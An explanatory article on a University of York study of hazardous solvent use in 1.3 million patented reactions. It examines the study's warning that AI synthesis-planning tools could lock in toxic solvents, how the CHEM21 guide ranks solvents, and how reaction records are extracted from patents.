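# Could AI synthesis tools lock in toxic solvents? The York study and its argument

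## What York reported and what the argument claims

In October 2026 the University of York announced a study of the solvents that chemists use, and warned that artificial intelligence (AI) software for planning chemical syntheses could make hazardous solvents harder to give up. Helen Sneddon, a professor at York's Green Chemistry Centre of Excellence, and Maarten Dobbelaere of Ghent University analysed more than 1.3 million patented reactions spanning four decades and published the study in *Angewandte Chemie International Edition*. According to the university's announcement, *York study warns AI synthesis tools could lock-in toxic solvent use* (2026), the use of hazardous solvents has barely changed since 1976, and they still make up more than 60% of the solvents in recently patented reactions.

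The announcement is dated 27 October 2026 in the chemistry department's own list, University of York's *2026 news* (2026). The story is sometimes dated to November, but the list shows no November item on the study. The article is somewhat older than the announcement, in which York called it "recently published" and could already point to coverage in *Nature* and in *Chemistry World*, the magazine of the Royal Society of Chemistry.

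Sneddon's centre has worked on this problem for years. It developed a solvent selection guide with Sanofi, GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and a consultancy. The guide is a table that ranks solvents by safety, health and environmental criteria. The University of York's *Redefining solvent selection* (2018) reported that the Green Chemistry Institute of the American Chemical Society then adopted the guide as its recommended method.

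### What a solvent does

A solvent is the main liquid in a mixture, in which the other substances are dissolved. According to Welton (2015), in *Solvents and sustainable chemistry*, chemical production uses solvents as the medium for reactions and to separate and purify the products. Dichloromethane, a small molecule of one carbon, two hydrogen and two chlorine atoms, is used for both. It has three properties that are useful at different points in an ordinary experiment: it dissolves a wide range of organic compounds, does not mix with water, and boils at about 40 °C.

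Suppose a chemist wants to join a carboxylic acid to an amine to form an amide, a type of bond found in many drugs. If both ingredients are solids, they will react poorly when simply mixed, so the chemist dissolves them in dichloromethane, adds a reagent that activates the acid, and stirs. The next step is extraction, in which the chemist shakes the mixture with water. Salts and other water-soluble leftovers move into the water, while the product stays in the dichloromethane. The two liquids settle into layers, and the chemist drains them off separately. Because dichloromethane boils at a low temperature, it evaporates easily and leaves the product behind.

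That product is usually still impure. Chemists often purify it by chromatography, washing it through a column of silica with a solvent so that different compounds come out at different times. This solvent often contains dichloromethane too, so a single experiment may use it three times. Welton lists both chromatography and amide coupling among the applications for which chemists have published guidance on doing without dichloromethane.

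Chemists normally use far more solvent than reactant, and Welton cites an estimate that solvents make up at least half of the material used to make a pharmaceutical. In many syntheses, most of the solvent is used to isolate and purify the product rather than to run the reaction.

Switching to a safer solvent may also lower the yield and create more waste, or require harsher conditions that take more energy, because the choice of solvent can change a reaction's outcome dramatically. Welton concludes that it is "somewhat naive" to regard any liquid as inherently green, and that the whole process matters. A chemist whose reaction already works in dichloromethane thus has a reason to keep using it, with or without AI software.

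### What a reaction record contains

Synthesis tools learn from reaction records, which are machine-readable entries that each describe one reaction. Their contents vary between collections. The schema in *RxnExBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models extract reactions from journal articles, is a fairly full example. It has fields for the reactants and their amounts, the products and their yields, reagents, catalysts, ligands, solvents, and the reaction's time and temperature. Most of the molecules are written in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text. Dichloromethane, for example, is ClCCl.

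For a learning system this can shrink a good deal. Sathyanarayana, Pappala and Warrier (2026), in *HiRes*, which presents a system for recommending reaction conditions, model a reaction R as

R = (𝓡, 𝓟, 𝓒)

where 𝓡 is the set of reactant molecules, 𝓟 the set of product molecules and 𝓒 the set of condition labels. The solvent is one of those labels. Their data have a vocabulary of 84 solvents, and a label of this kind carries no information about whether the solvent is more or less harmful than the other 83.

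Software extracts many of these records from patent text and makes mistakes. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled a set of chemistry tasks for AI agents (language models that can operate other software). They found that one large collection listed palladium, a metal used as a catalyst, as a solvent in thousands of reactions. They also excluded 52,940 reactions because the reported conditions conflicted.

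Even a correct record shows only what the chemist did, not whether they tried another solvent or would have got the same yield with it. The patent-derived collection that Sathyanarayana and colleagues used holds 680,741 reactions. Its training portion includes 19,748 groups of duplicates in which the same reaction appears with more than one valid set of conditions, so for those reactions, at least, a single record omits other conditions that worked.

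### Finding a route and choosing the conditions

A synthesis tool may propose the steps for making a molecule, the conditions for each step, or both. Proposing the steps is called retrosynthesis, which Sun, Shen and colleagues (2026) define in *Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage* as the task of identifying possible precursors to a target molecule. Given the amide from the example above, a tool would work backwards to the acid and the amine. If the acid is not for sale, the tool looks for its precursors, and continues until a chemist can buy every starting material. The result is a tree of molecules with the target at the top, and it need not specify any solvents.

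Condition recommendation predicts the catalyst, reagents, solvent and temperature for one step of that tree, whose reactants and product are already fixed. Tu, Choure and colleagues (2025), in *ASKCOS*, describe an open source planning suite that does this in a separate module. A chemist with a promising route can request conditions one step at a time, and the software returns several alternatives in a table. Tu and colleagues call the prediction of conditions "an often overlooked aspect of synthesis planning."

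Liu and colleagues also test the two abilities separately. In their retrosynthesis task, an agent submits up to ten routes and gets credit if one of them is the route from the patent. In their conditions task, it submits up to ten sets of reagents, solvents and temperature. A set counts as correct only if every component matches the published answer and the temperature is within 10 °C of it, so a safer solvent that would work equally well gets no credit unless it is in the published answer.

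York's warning applies most directly to tools that recommend reaction conditions. The University of York writes of "AI-assisted synthesis planning tools" in general, but a tool that performs only retrosynthesis does not choose a solvent. It influences the choice indirectly, because the route determines which types of reaction the chemist will run, and many types have customary solvents. Some tools, including parts of the suite that Tu and colleagues describe, also link each suggestion to the published reactions behind it, and a chemist who follows the link may find a solvent there and adopt it.

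### The warning as four premises

York's announcement is a news item and does not set out its reasoning step by step. What follows is a reconstruction, a list of the claims that a reader would have to accept for the warning to hold:

1. Patented reactions mostly use hazardous solvents, and this has not improved.
2. Tools trained on records of those reactions suggest the solvents that are common in them.
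3. Chemists follow the suggestions, and the results enter later training data.
4. No other force corrects the pattern.

The argument's conclusion is that synthesis tools will lock in hazardous solvents. Lock-in here means that past choices keep a worse option in use although a better one is available. The conclusion therefore also depends on the assumption that a safer solvent would work for a good share of these reactions.

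The University of York states the first two premises outright. The claim about patents is the study's main result. The announcement also predicts that the tools "will systematically favour the hazardous solvents that dominate training data". York presents this prediction as a key finding, but it is an inference from the 1.3 million reactions that Sneddon and Dobbelaere analysed, which are evidence of what chemists have patented. Tu and colleagues make a similar but milder remark about their own software, whose models "may recapitulate popular patterns and trends in data".

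The conclusion depends on chemists following the tools' suggestions, a premise the announcement leaves largely implicit. The hints are York's description of the tools as "embedding" past choices and the file name of the picture at the top of the page, "toxic_solvent_feedback_loop". Such a loop would work roughly as follows. A tool suggests dichloromethane for an amide coupling, and the chemist accepts. The chemist's employer patents the new compound along with the procedure for making it. Software extracts a record from the patent, and a developer trains the next model on a collection that includes it, so the training data contain one more example of dichloromethane being used. There is no feedback loop if chemists routinely overrule the suggestion or if their results never reach a training set.

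"Training data" in this premise has to include the past reactions that some tools look up when they receive a request. Sun and colleagues trained a retrosynthesis model on records from before 2017 and then let it consult records up to 2024, with no further training. On a test set of reactions from 2001 to 2024, its first suggestion was correct in 70.7% of cases, up from 58.6%. Sathyanarayana and colleagues apply the same idea to solvents and other reaction conditions. With such tools, a new record can affect suggestions as soon as it is in the database, so the feedback loop could run faster than if records took effect only after retraining.

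The fourth premise, that no other force corrects the pattern, is also left implicit. The University of York's announcement begins its sentence about the tools with "Without deliberate intervention", so York is predicting only what happens if nobody steps in. An unconditional forecast would need the fourth premise, which is broader than York's condition. A developer who changes a tool to prefer safer solvents is intervening deliberately. A law or an employer's rule restricting a solvent is also deliberate, but may have nothing to do with AI. A rise in a solvent's price is not deliberate, yet could still change what chemists use. The conclusion follows only if all of these are absent or too weak to matter.

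The announcement also varies in how much it claims. In its summary line, the tools "could" make the reliance on hazardous solvents "even harder to break", while in the first full paragraph York warns that AI could make the problem "significantly worse". If only the premises about patents and tools are true, the tools repeat the existing mix of solvents, and chemists may be no more attached to it than before. For the habit to become harder to break, the tools' suggestions have to feed into the data that later tools are trained on, and the correcting forces have to fail. For the problem to become worse, the share or the volume of hazardous solvents has to grow. The share could grow through amplification, in which a tool suggests hazardous solvents more often than they occur in its training data. The volume could grow because chemists run more reactions. York notes that the tools are used to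 speed up the discovery of drugs and materials, and if they succeed, the same share of hazardous solvents would mean a larger volume of them.

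## How solvents are ranked as hazardous or recommended

York's figure of more than 60% depends on which solvents count as hazardous, but the University of York does not name the guide used to classify them. It may be CHEM21, which Sneddon's centre helped to develop and which takes its name from the research project that produced it. Sneddon is one of its authors, and York's announcement uses the label "recommended", as CHEM21 does. But Sanofi's guide also has a "recommended" class, and Sneddon is also an author of the revised guide from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which Alder, Hayler and colleagues present in *Updating and Expanding GSK's Solvent Sustainability Guide*. Whichever guide the study used, CHEM21 is the most useful one to work through, because its authors published the whole calculation.

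### The four classes

Prat, Wells and colleagues (2015), who wrote the CHEM21 guide, define its classes by what a chemist should do with the solvent:

- **Recommended:** test these solvents first, unless they are chemically incompatible with the process.
- **Problematic:** these are usable in the laboratory and for kilogram batches, but a pilot plant or factory will need specific precautions or a lot of energy.
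- **Hazardous:** the constraints on scaling up are very strong, and finding a substitute during process development is a priority.
- **Highly hazardous:** avoid these even in the laboratory.

The definitions reflect the needs of drug companies, which start with a few grams of a compound and may end up making tonnes. Under the guide, a chemist may run a small reaction in a hazardous solvent but should test a recommended one first. Prat and colleagues concede that they cannot draw a clear line between hazardous and highly hazardous solvents, because companies ban different ones.

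### How the scoring works

CHEM21 gives each solvent three scores from 1 to 10, for safety, health and environment, with 10 the worst. Scores of 1 to 3 are green, 4 to 6 yellow, and 7 to 10 red.

The safety score mostly measures flammability. It starts from the flash point, the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite. A flash point above 60 °C scores 1, one between 24 and 60 °C scores 3, one between 0 and 23 °C scores 4, one between −20 °C and zero scores 5, and one below −20 °C scores 7. A solvent gets another point each for igniting by itself below 200 °C, building up static electricity, and readily forming explosive peroxides. Diethyl ether has a flash point of −45 °C and all three of these additional hazards, so it scores 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10.

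The health score comes from hazard statements, the standard warnings that suppliers must put on chemical labels, each with a code such as H319 for serious eye irritation. Only the most severe statement counts. Eye irritation scores 2 and serious eye damage 4. A solvent that authorities suspect of causing cancer or harming reproduction scores 6, and one with stronger evidence for either scores 9. Solvents that boil below 85 °C get one more point, because workers are more likely to breathe them in. If the toxicity data are incomplete, the score is at least 5, so that a lack of testing does not make a solvent look safe.

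The environment score rises if a solvent's boiling point is too low or too high. Solvents with low boiling points escape into the air, while those with high boiling points are hard to recycle and to remove from the product. Water scores 1. Other solvents score 3 if they boil at 70 to 139 °C, 5 if they boil at 50 to 69 °C or 140 to 200 °C, and 7 if they boil outside those ranges. A warning about harm to aquatic life can raise the score to 5 or 7, and damage to the ozone layer raises it to 10.

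A simple rule then turns the three scores into a provisional class, which the guide calls the "ranking by default":

1. If any score is 8 or more, or two scores are red, the solvent is hazardous.
2. Otherwise, if one score is 7 or two are yellow, it is problematic.
3. All other solvents are recommended.

Prat and colleagues leave each institution to decide which solvents are highly hazardous. They based their rule on a solvent's worst scores instead of its total because a total could hide a serious problem. In their table, for example, tetrahydrofuran (THF), a common ether, scores 6, 7 and 5, for a total of 18, while N,N-dimethylformamide (DMF) scores 3, 9 and 5, for a total of 17. A total would make DMF look slightly better, although its label carries a warning that it may damage fertility or the unborn child, and THF's worst warning is a suspicion of cancer. The rule classifies DMF as hazardous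 and THF as problematic.

The table below gives the scores of four solvents, including dichloromethane from the earlier amide example. The scores come from the ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's online version of the guide, *The CHEM21 Solvent Selection Guide*. The Roundtable is a group of drug companies within the American Chemical Society's Green Chemistry Institute.

| Solvent | Safety | Health | Environment | Class |
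|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dichloromethane | 1 | 7 | 7 | Hazardous |
| DMF | 3 | 9 | 5 | Hazardous |
| 2-Methyltetrahydrofuran | 6 | 5 | 3 | Problematic |
| Ethyl acetate | 5 | 3 | 3 | Recommended |

Dichloromethane has no flash point, so its safety score is 1. It is labelled as a suspected carcinogen, which gives it a health score of 6, and its boiling point of 40 °C raises that to 7. The boiling point also gives it an environment score of 7. It is ranked as hazardous because its health and environment scores are both red.

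DMF, by contrast, is hazardous because of its reproductive warning, which is enough on its own to put it in that class. Its flash point of 58 °C and boiling point of 153 °C give unremarkable scores of 3 and 5.

2-Methyltetrahydrofuran is a close relative of THF that manufacturers can make from plant material. Its safety score is 5 for a flash point of −11 °C plus 1 for its tendency to form peroxides. Its health score is 4 for serious eye damage plus 1 for a boiling point of 80 °C. Both scores are yellow, which makes it problematic, the same class as THF, although Prat and colleagues note that it has health and environmental advantages over THF.

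Ethyl acetate, used in nail varnish remover, is the second most flammable of the four, after 2-methyltetrahydrofuran. Its health score is 3, with 2 points for irritating the eyes and 1 for boiling at 77 °C. Because it has only one yellow score, it ranks as recommended.

Both of dichloromethane's red scores depend on its low boiling point, which is also part of its appeal. A liquid with the same cancer warning, no flash point and no environmental warning, but a boiling point of 110 °C, would score 1, 6 and 3, and the rule would recommend it. Few chemists would be happy with that result, and the rule gave similar results for some real solvents in the guide.

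### When the authors overruled the formula

Chloroform, a close relative of dichloromethane, has the same health score of 7. But it boils at 61 °C, so its environment score is only 5. With only one red score, it is ranked as problematic. Pyridine, which chemists also use as a base, scores 3, 2 and 3, so it is ranked as recommended by the formula.

The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable calls the formula's results for chloroform and pyridine "not acceptable". The formula relies on hazard statements, which do not reflect how little of either vapour authorities allow in workplace air. Prat and colleagues compare occupational exposure limits for chloroform of 2 parts per million (ppm) in France and 0.5 ppm in Germany. The French limit for dichloromethane is much higher, at 50 ppm. Pyridine's limits range from 1 to 5 ppm, compared with 500 ppm or more for acetone. They therefore moved chloroform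 to highly hazardous and pyridine to hazardous.

Prat and colleagues decided not to build exposure limits into the formula because newer solvents have none and countries disagree about the limits for older ones. An American expert body, for example, allows 10 ppm of chloroform, 20 times the German limit.

The authors also moved some solvents to a better category. Methanol is problematic by default, but they recommend it because its exposure limits are fairly high and consistent and making it takes little energy. They also promoted acetone, which evaporates easily but is not toxic and breaks down readily in the environment. They moved cyclohexanone from recommended to problematic, partly because manufacturers make it from benzene and partly because they wanted to favour other ketones. That preference is a policy choice, and another group could reasonably have decided otherwise.

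Prat and colleagues tested the formula on 36 solvents that already had a clear rank from a survey of older guides, and it gave the same class for 29 of them, or 81%. A few label codes and physical properties can therefore reproduce most of what industry experts had already decided. The result is weaker evidence that the classes track actual harm, because the test compared them with the older guides. Those guides also influenced the formula's design. Prat and colleagues explain that stricter safety scores would have matched the guides less well.

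Classes also change with new evidence. The survey had listed sulfolane, a polar solvent, as recommended. Then a study in rats suggested that it could affect the development of the unborn child, and CHEM21 ranked it as hazardous. The same reaction in sulfolane would therefore count as using a recommended solvent under the older list and a hazardous one under the newer list. Applying a current list to patents from the 1970s means judging them partly by toxicology that chemists did not have at the time. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but the results are weak evidence of whether those chemists were careless.

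Since 2015, the European Union has added four hazard classes to its chemical labelling rules. *CLP* (Stapelfeld, 2026) describes them for the coatings industry. The new classes cover chemicals that disrupt hormones, and chemicals that persist in the environment and either accumulate in living things or spread through water. Suppliers have had to apply them to new substances since May 2025. CHEM21's published scoring tables have no entry for these classes, so a solvent could be assigned to one and keep its old scores until someone revises the tables.

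### Where guides disagree

The CHEM21 project began with a survey of older guides. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Survey of Solvent Selection Guides* compared the guides of AstraZeneca, GSK, Pfizer, Sanofi and the Roundtable on the 51 solvents that appeared most often. Three of the five guides gave separate scores without a clear overall ranking, so the survey reduced their criteria to one each for safety, health and environment, and then sorted the solvents into three groups of similar size.

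The rankings clearly agreed on 34 of the 51 solvents. The other 17 fell between two classes. tert-Butanol, for instance, was "preferred" at Pfizer, while Sanofi advised chemists to replace it. Eleven of the 17, including methanol and acetone, were between recommended and problematic. The remaining six were between problematic and hazardous, including dichloromethane and THF, two everyday solvents in organic chemistry. CHEM21 later placed dichloromethane in the hazardous class and THF in the problematic one.

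The University of York's *Solvent Selection Guide* page gives the "many discrepancies" between guides as a reason for developing a unified one. Eastman et al. (2015), however, find the company guides broadly similar, with typically small differences that come from the number and kind of variables in each assessment. The survey partly supports both views. The guides agree about the extremes, with all the evidence putting ethanol among the good solvents and benzene among the bad ones. They disagree about solvents near the boundary between classes, where a small difference in judgement is enough to change the class. This may hardly matter to a chemist choosing a solvent, since the warning about dichloromethane is much the same in either class, but it matters a great deal to someone counting the solvents in each class.

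### Hazard, risk and life-cycle impact

A solvent's hazard is its capacity to cause harm. Its risk depends on both that hazard and exposure, which is how much of it reaches people or the environment in a particular use. Benzene is equally hazardous in a sealed bottle and in an open tray, but the open tray puts people in the room at far greater risk.

CHEM21 mainly ranks solvents by hazard. It adds a health point for volatile solvents as a rough allowance for exposure, but that point is the same for a chemist at a good fume hood and a worker beside a leaking drum. Prat and colleagues defend their fairly mild scores for flammable solvents by pointing out that drug factories keep their solvents contained, use nitrogen to keep air out and ground their equipment. This is an argument about risk, and it holds only where those precautions exist.

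A solvent's life-cycle impact includes the effects of making, recycling and disposing of it, which measures of hazard and of risk during use don't cover. A solvent that is fairly harmless in the flask may still take a lot of energy to produce. Prat and colleagues wanted to include a carbon footprint or total energy demand, but when they compared their own companies' data, the figures for some solvents differed widely. The only clear result was that THF takes the most energy to make. They left the measure out and describe their environment score as incomplete. *GreenSOL*, an interactive guide by Psillakis, Mondello and colleagues, gives separate scores for a solvent's production, use and waste, as well as a composite score.

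Solvent manufacture and disposal are large parts of the problem in the drug industry. *The green solvent* (Winterton, 2021) cites an estimate that solvents may account for as much as 80% of the life-cycle process waste, excluding water, from making active drug ingredients. With that much solvent, using less or recycling more can help as much as switching to another one, but a guide that ranks solvents individually cannot show this.

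### Why "bio-based" does not mean safe

"Bio-based" describes where a solvent's carbon comes from. Prat and colleagues propose three bands: more than 95% of the carbon from renewable sources, 50 to 95%, and 25 to 50%. They count a solvent below 25% as petrochemical. The carbon's source does not affect toxicity. Ethanol from sugar is the same molecule as ethanol from oil, and is just as flammable.

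Solvents made from plants can still be hazardous. Manufacturers make tetrahydrofurfuryl alcohol from plant material, but European regulators have classified it as toxic to the unborn child. That gives it a health score of 9, the same as DMF, and a ranking of hazardous. Limonene, from citrus waste, and turpentine, from pine resin, are both ranked as problematic, partly because they are toxic to aquatic life.

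A bio-based solvent can rank poorly for reasons other than toxicity. Glycerol, a common food ingredient, has no hazard statement and scores 1 for both safety and health. But it boils at 290 °C, which makes it awkward to distil and gives it an environment score of 7, so it is ranked "problematic", the same class as toluene. Other bio-based solvents are problematic mainly because data are missing. A solvent without full European registration scores at least 5 for both health and environment, and two yellow scores are enough to rule out a recommendation.

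The word "green" needs the same care. Winterton looks at research on organic solar cells, where scientists trying to replace chlorinated solvents often call the replacements green with little evidence. These replacements include xylenes, THF and even chlorobenzene, which is itself chlorinated. One of the papers says it uses "green" only to mean greener than the traditional halogenated solvents, which include chlorinated ones.

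### York's guide to 365 solvents

Two weeks before announcing the patent study, York announced an interactive guide to 365 solvents that tries to deal with several of these problems. The University of York's *Plug and play* (2026) objects that existing guides apply "one-size-fits-all hazard rankings", which may not reflect the risk in a particular process. The new guide, built by James Sherwood and Avtar Matharu of the same centre as Sneddon, estimates health risk, climate impact, freshwater use and how far a reaction will proceed in each solvent. The guide follows the European Commission's Safe and Sustainable by Design framework, a voluntary scheme for replacing hazardous substances.

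The methods page of the web app, SSbD SSG's *Sources and methods*, explains that the health assessment uses a risk characterisation ratio, which compares exposure with the occupational limit:

risk characterisation ratio = estimated exposure ÷ occupational exposure limit

A ratio above 1 means that workers would breathe in more solvent vapour than the limit allows. If a process exposes workers to 5 ppm, the French limits that Prat and colleagues list give a ratio of 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1 for dichloromethane and 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 for chloroform. CHEM21's formula gave the two solvents the same health score, and the CHEM21 team had to separate them by hand, whereas the ratio separates them automatically. The ratio also changes with the process. If dichloromethane evaporates from an open vessel and the exposure rises to 75 ppm, its ratio becomes 1.5.

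The app's analysis depends on what the user enters, so there is no single ranking for everyone. For example, hypothetical solvents A and B have risk ratios of 0.2 and 0.6, but A has twice the climate impact of B. A user who wants the lowest risk to workers will choose A. Another user may accept any ratio below 1 and choose B for its smaller climate impact. If the process moves to a more open vessel and exposure rises fourfold, the ratios become 0.8 and 2.4. B is then over the limit, so both users should choose A.

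This flexibility requires information that a simple table does not. To predict conversion, the user has to know how the solvent affects the speed of the reaction, although the app includes data for some preset reactions. Some of the physical properties are predictions. The app also ignores the hazards of reactants and catalysts, and its developers warn that actual conditions may differ from the modelled ones. A chemist in a hurry may well prefer CHEM21's four classes and colour code. The classes are also easy to build into other software. *Solvent flashcards* (2024), for example, describes a visual tool that uses them and that began as part of an electronic laboratory notebook.

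### How one solvent can change a percentage

A risk-based guide would be hard to apply to patents because a typical reaction record lists the solvent but not the ventilation, equipment or workers' exposure. Classifying the solvents in more than a million reactions will almost certainly require fixed classes, and the result will then depend on where the guide sets the boundaries between them.

The following numbers are invented. Two sets of 100 reactions, one from an earlier decade and one recent, each use five solvents. In the recent set, chemists have replaced some of the dichloromethane with THF, and nothing else has changed.

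| Solvent | Earlier reactions | Recent reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Dichloromethane | 35 | 25 |
| DMF | 20 | 20 |
| THF | 10 | 20 |
| Toluene | 15 | 15 |
| Ethyl acetate | 20 | 20 |

In CHEM21, dichloromethane and DMF are hazardous, while THF and toluene are problematic. But the survey of older guides left both dichloromethane and THF undecided between those two classes, so a careful guide could place either of them on either side. That gives four possible results:

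| Solvents classed as hazardous | Earlier share | Recent share |
|---|---|---|
| DMF and dichloromethane (as in CHEM21) | 55% | 45% |
| DMF, dichloromethane and THF | 65% | 65% |
| DMF and THF | 30% | 40% |
| DMF only | 20% | 20% |

For the same reactions, both the recent share of hazardous solvents, which ranges from 20% to 65%, and the trend over time depend on how solvents are classified. Under CHEM21, chemists have improved. If THF is also classed as hazardous, they have made no progress, and if dichloromethane is then classed as problematic, they have got worse.

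Real patents contain many more solvents, and reclassifying a rare one would barely change the total. To interpret York's figure, it would therefore help most to know how the study classified the most common solvents, especially dichloromethane and THF.

The share of recommended solvents is 20% in every version of the example because ethyl acetate is always classed as recommended. The York study also reports that this share stayed small throughout the four decades. That finding doesn't depend on whether dichloromethane or THF is classed as hazardous or problematic, since neither class counts as recommended. It could change if methanol and acetone were classed differently, because CHEM21 lists them as recommended only after its authors overruled their own formula.

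## What patents reveal about solvent use

York's first premise is that patented reactions mostly use hazardous solvents and have not improved. This is based on a count of more than 1.3 million records. The University of York puts the share of hazardous solvents in recent patents at more than 60%, and says their use has "barely changed". It gives no figure for 1976 or for the share of recommended solvents, so the change could be one percentage point or several.

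The 60% is a share of solvents, not of reactions, and the two shares can differ. If ten reactions each use a mixture of dichloromethane and methanol, half of the solvents are hazardous, but all ten reactions use a hazardous one. The two shares are certain to match only when every reaction uses a single solvent.

### From patent text to reaction record

Collections of this size come from software that extracts data from patents. Patents suit this because patent offices publish them openly and applicants have to describe examples of their invention. In a chemical patent, these examples are usually recipes for particular compounds, written in a very uniform style. *Mining chemical information from open patents* (Jessop, Adams and Murray-Rust, 2011) describes an early system, PatentEye, which extracted 4,444 reactions from 667 European patents. *Extraction of chemical structures and reactions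 from the literature* (Lowe, 2012), a doctoral thesis from the same Cambridge department, describes a system that processed about 65,000 US patent applications. The two systems work through similar steps.

The software first has to find the recipes in patents that may run to several hundred pages. Jessop and colleagues sorted 800 paragraphs by hand and trained a statistical classifier on some of them. It recognised 96.6% of the experimental paragraphs it had not been trained on. When the classifier misses a paragraph, the whole reaction is lost, including the solvent. Many recipes are also incomplete because the applicant refers to an earlier example instead of repeating the details. Lowe's software does not fill in the missing details, so the solvent may be absent even when the reaction is in the collection.

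Next, the software recognises chemical names and converts them to structures. The same solvent may appear as dichloromethane, DCM or CH₂Cl₂. The software translates systematic names by rule and looks up abbreviations and formulae in a dictionary, which Lowe expanded from 81 entries to 260. Errors in the text can make both methods fail. NextMove Software, the company behind a commercial successor to Lowe's collection, describes some of these errors in *13,118,970 Reactions and Counting* (2021). In patents that exist only as scanned pages, some chemical names are too corrupted to recover, and some have a paragraph break in the middle.

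The most important step for counting solvents is assigning each substance a role, which in Lowe's system is product, reactant, solvent or catalyst. The system labels a substance a solvent if the grammar suggests it, for example when the substance follows the word "in" or appears in a phrase about dissolving something. If the text indicates no other role, the system labels the substance a reactant. If this leaves a reaction with no solvent, the software may relabel a substance as a solvent if it has no stated amount and matches a list of known solvents.

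A patent that includes the amide coupling described earlier might report dissolving the acid in 20 ml of dichloromethane, adding the amine, washing the mixture with water, and purifying the product with dichloromethane and methanol. Lowe's software would record dichloromethane once, as the reaction solvent, and would not record the methanol. It is designed to ignore the work-up, which is everything the chemist does after the reaction to isolate the product, and it recognises the start of the work-up by verbs such as "wash", "filter" and "purify". Lowe and Mayfield (2020) confirm in *Extraction of reactions from patents using grammars* that a later version still ignores work-up chemicals. A count based on such records covers only reaction solvents, although purification often takes more solvent than the reaction does.

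Finally, the software tries to trace every atom of the product back to a reactant. If it can't, it tries reclassifying a solvent as a reactant, and if that fails too, it usually rejects the reaction. Reclassifying is sensible when methanol is both solvent and reactant, as when a chemist uses it to turn an acid into its methyl ester. But the software can't record both roles, so it no longer counts the methanol as a solvent.

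### How much the errors could matter

Lowe checked 100 extracted reactions by hand. The software had labelled 85 of 99 solvents correctly, compared with 241 of 244 reactants and 10 of 24 catalysts. It missed solvents that patents mentioned in brackets after another substance, and those implied by adjectives such as "aqueous" and "methanolic".

Later systems fixed only some of these problems. NextMove Software announced in 2021 that it was capturing more solvents and solvent mixtures, and that its changes had increased the number of reactions found in existing US and European patents by about 15%. But *From Tokenization to Self-Supervision*, which describes a top-ranked entry in a 2020 competition for extracting reactions from patents, lists confusion between solvents and reagents or catalysts among the system's main errors.

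By a rough calculation, missing solvents at a rate like Lowe's would not overturn York's finding that most solvents in patents are hazardous. Suppose a collection misses 14 of every 100 solvents, and 60% of the 86 it captures, or about 52, are hazardous. The true share is 52% if none of the missing 14 are hazardous and 66% if all of them are. Wrongly labelling something as a solvent is probably less of a problem. Palladium appears as a solvent in thousands of records, but no selection guide ranks it, so a study that classifies solvents with a guide would probably drop it.

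The known errors make the share of hazardous solvents look somewhat larger than it is, because they undercount water and methanol, which CHEM21 does not rank as hazardous. The adjectives that Lowe's software missed refer to these two solvents, and methanol is also a likely candidate for reclassification as a reactant.

An error distorts the trend since 1976 only if it changes over time and affects some solvents more than others. Jessop and colleagues expected patents from the last century to be harder to process, because many would need software to convert page images into text. If that software misreads dichloromethane and ethyl acetate equally often, the early collection will be smaller but the shares will be about right. A steady bias would also have little effect on the trend, since it would raise every decade's share by a similar amount. But if the errors did shift, the 14-percentage-point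 range calculated above is wide enough to hide a modest improvement.

### The open collection of US patents

The best-known open collection is Lowe's *Chemical reactions from US patents (1976-Sep2016)* (2017). Each record includes the patent number and year, so counting solvents over time is straightforward. *Found in Translation* (2017), a study of predicting reaction products, reported that every openly available reaction collection at the time derived from Lowe's work, and that the part covering granted patents contained 1,808,938 reactions.

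Lowe filtered the collection to remove common extraction mistakes. One filter requires the product to have more than eight atoms other than hydrogen. Acetic acid has four, so the filter would exclude processes for making it and many other simple bulk chemicals. The collection therefore mostly covers the synthesis of larger molecules such as drug candidates.

The patent data is still noisy. *CompleteRXN* (2026) found that only about 4.8% of its reactions are balanced, meaning that the same atoms appear on both sides. Most of the gaps are by-products that the patents never mentioned, which do not affect a count of solvents, but some records confuse reactants with solvents. Such labels can greatly affect how many records survive cleaning. *ORDerly*, a project that prepares reaction data for machine learning, started with 1,771,032 records and removed those with too many reactants. This left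 518,369 records when it took the roles from the extracted labels, and 1,627,929 when it took them from the text string that summarises each reaction. The difference is probably because Lowe's software labels a substance a reactant when it cannot determine the substance's role.

York does not name its source when it reports the results, and the number of reactions is not enough to identify it. Lowe's collection could shrink to 1.3 million reactions after cleaning. Van der Lingen's *Reaction SMILES CRD 1.37M dataset* (2025) is also about the right size, with US patents from 1976 to 2024 and a small share of academic papers. NextMove Software's commercial collection also begins in 1976, the earliest year covered by the bulk downloads of US patents when Jessop and colleagues described them.

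Knowing the source of the data would clarify what York means by "recently patented". Lowe's collection ends in September 2016, so its most recent reactions are now ten years old. Four decades from 1976 would also end in about 2016, but a round number in a news item is weak evidence that the study used Lowe's collection. If the data do stop there, the study cannot show whether chemists have changed their habits since.

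Patent data also contain many duplicate reactions, because the same text often appears in a patent application and again in the granted patent, and companies file in several countries. NextMove Software counted 13,118,970 records in its 2021 release but only 4,212,894 unique reactions. Counting every copy would give extra weight to inventions that companies protected widely. Van der Lingen removed duplicates, while Lowe warns users that they are frequent.

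Even without duplicates, a few patents supply a large share of the reactions. In Lowe's 2012 extraction, the 1.59% of patents with more than 100 reactions each supplied 41% of the total. A company that makes 300 related compounds by one procedure in DMF will add 300 reactions, although its chemists may have chosen the solvent only once. The share of reactions that use hazardous solvents is therefore a poor guide to how often chemists choose them, but it fairly describes the data a model would be trained on.

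A few solvents also dominate. Lowe found 627 different structures labelled as solvents, some by mistake, but each of the top three appeared more often than all those below fifteenth place combined. York's 60% therefore depends heavily on how the most common solvents are classified.

### The Green Chain Reaction

Before Sneddon and Dobbelaere looked for a trend in patents, the PatentEye team invited the public in 2010 to help find out whether published reactions were getting greener. The month-long project was called the Green Chain Reaction, and Jessop and colleagues reported the results in their 2011 paper. Each volunteer installed the software, ran it on one of the 500 available weeks of European patents, and uploaded a tally of the solvents. Some could not take part because the software failed on their computers, and the team sometimes released corrections daily. They analysed about 100,000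 patents in all.

The software identified solvents from phrases such as "dissolved in ethyl acetate" and checked each name against Wikipedia. Almost everything it identified was a solvent, with an apparent precision above 99.9%. But the team did not know how many solvents the software had missed. They also ran out of time to combine different names for the same solvent, so dichloromethane and CH₂Cl₂ had separate totals.

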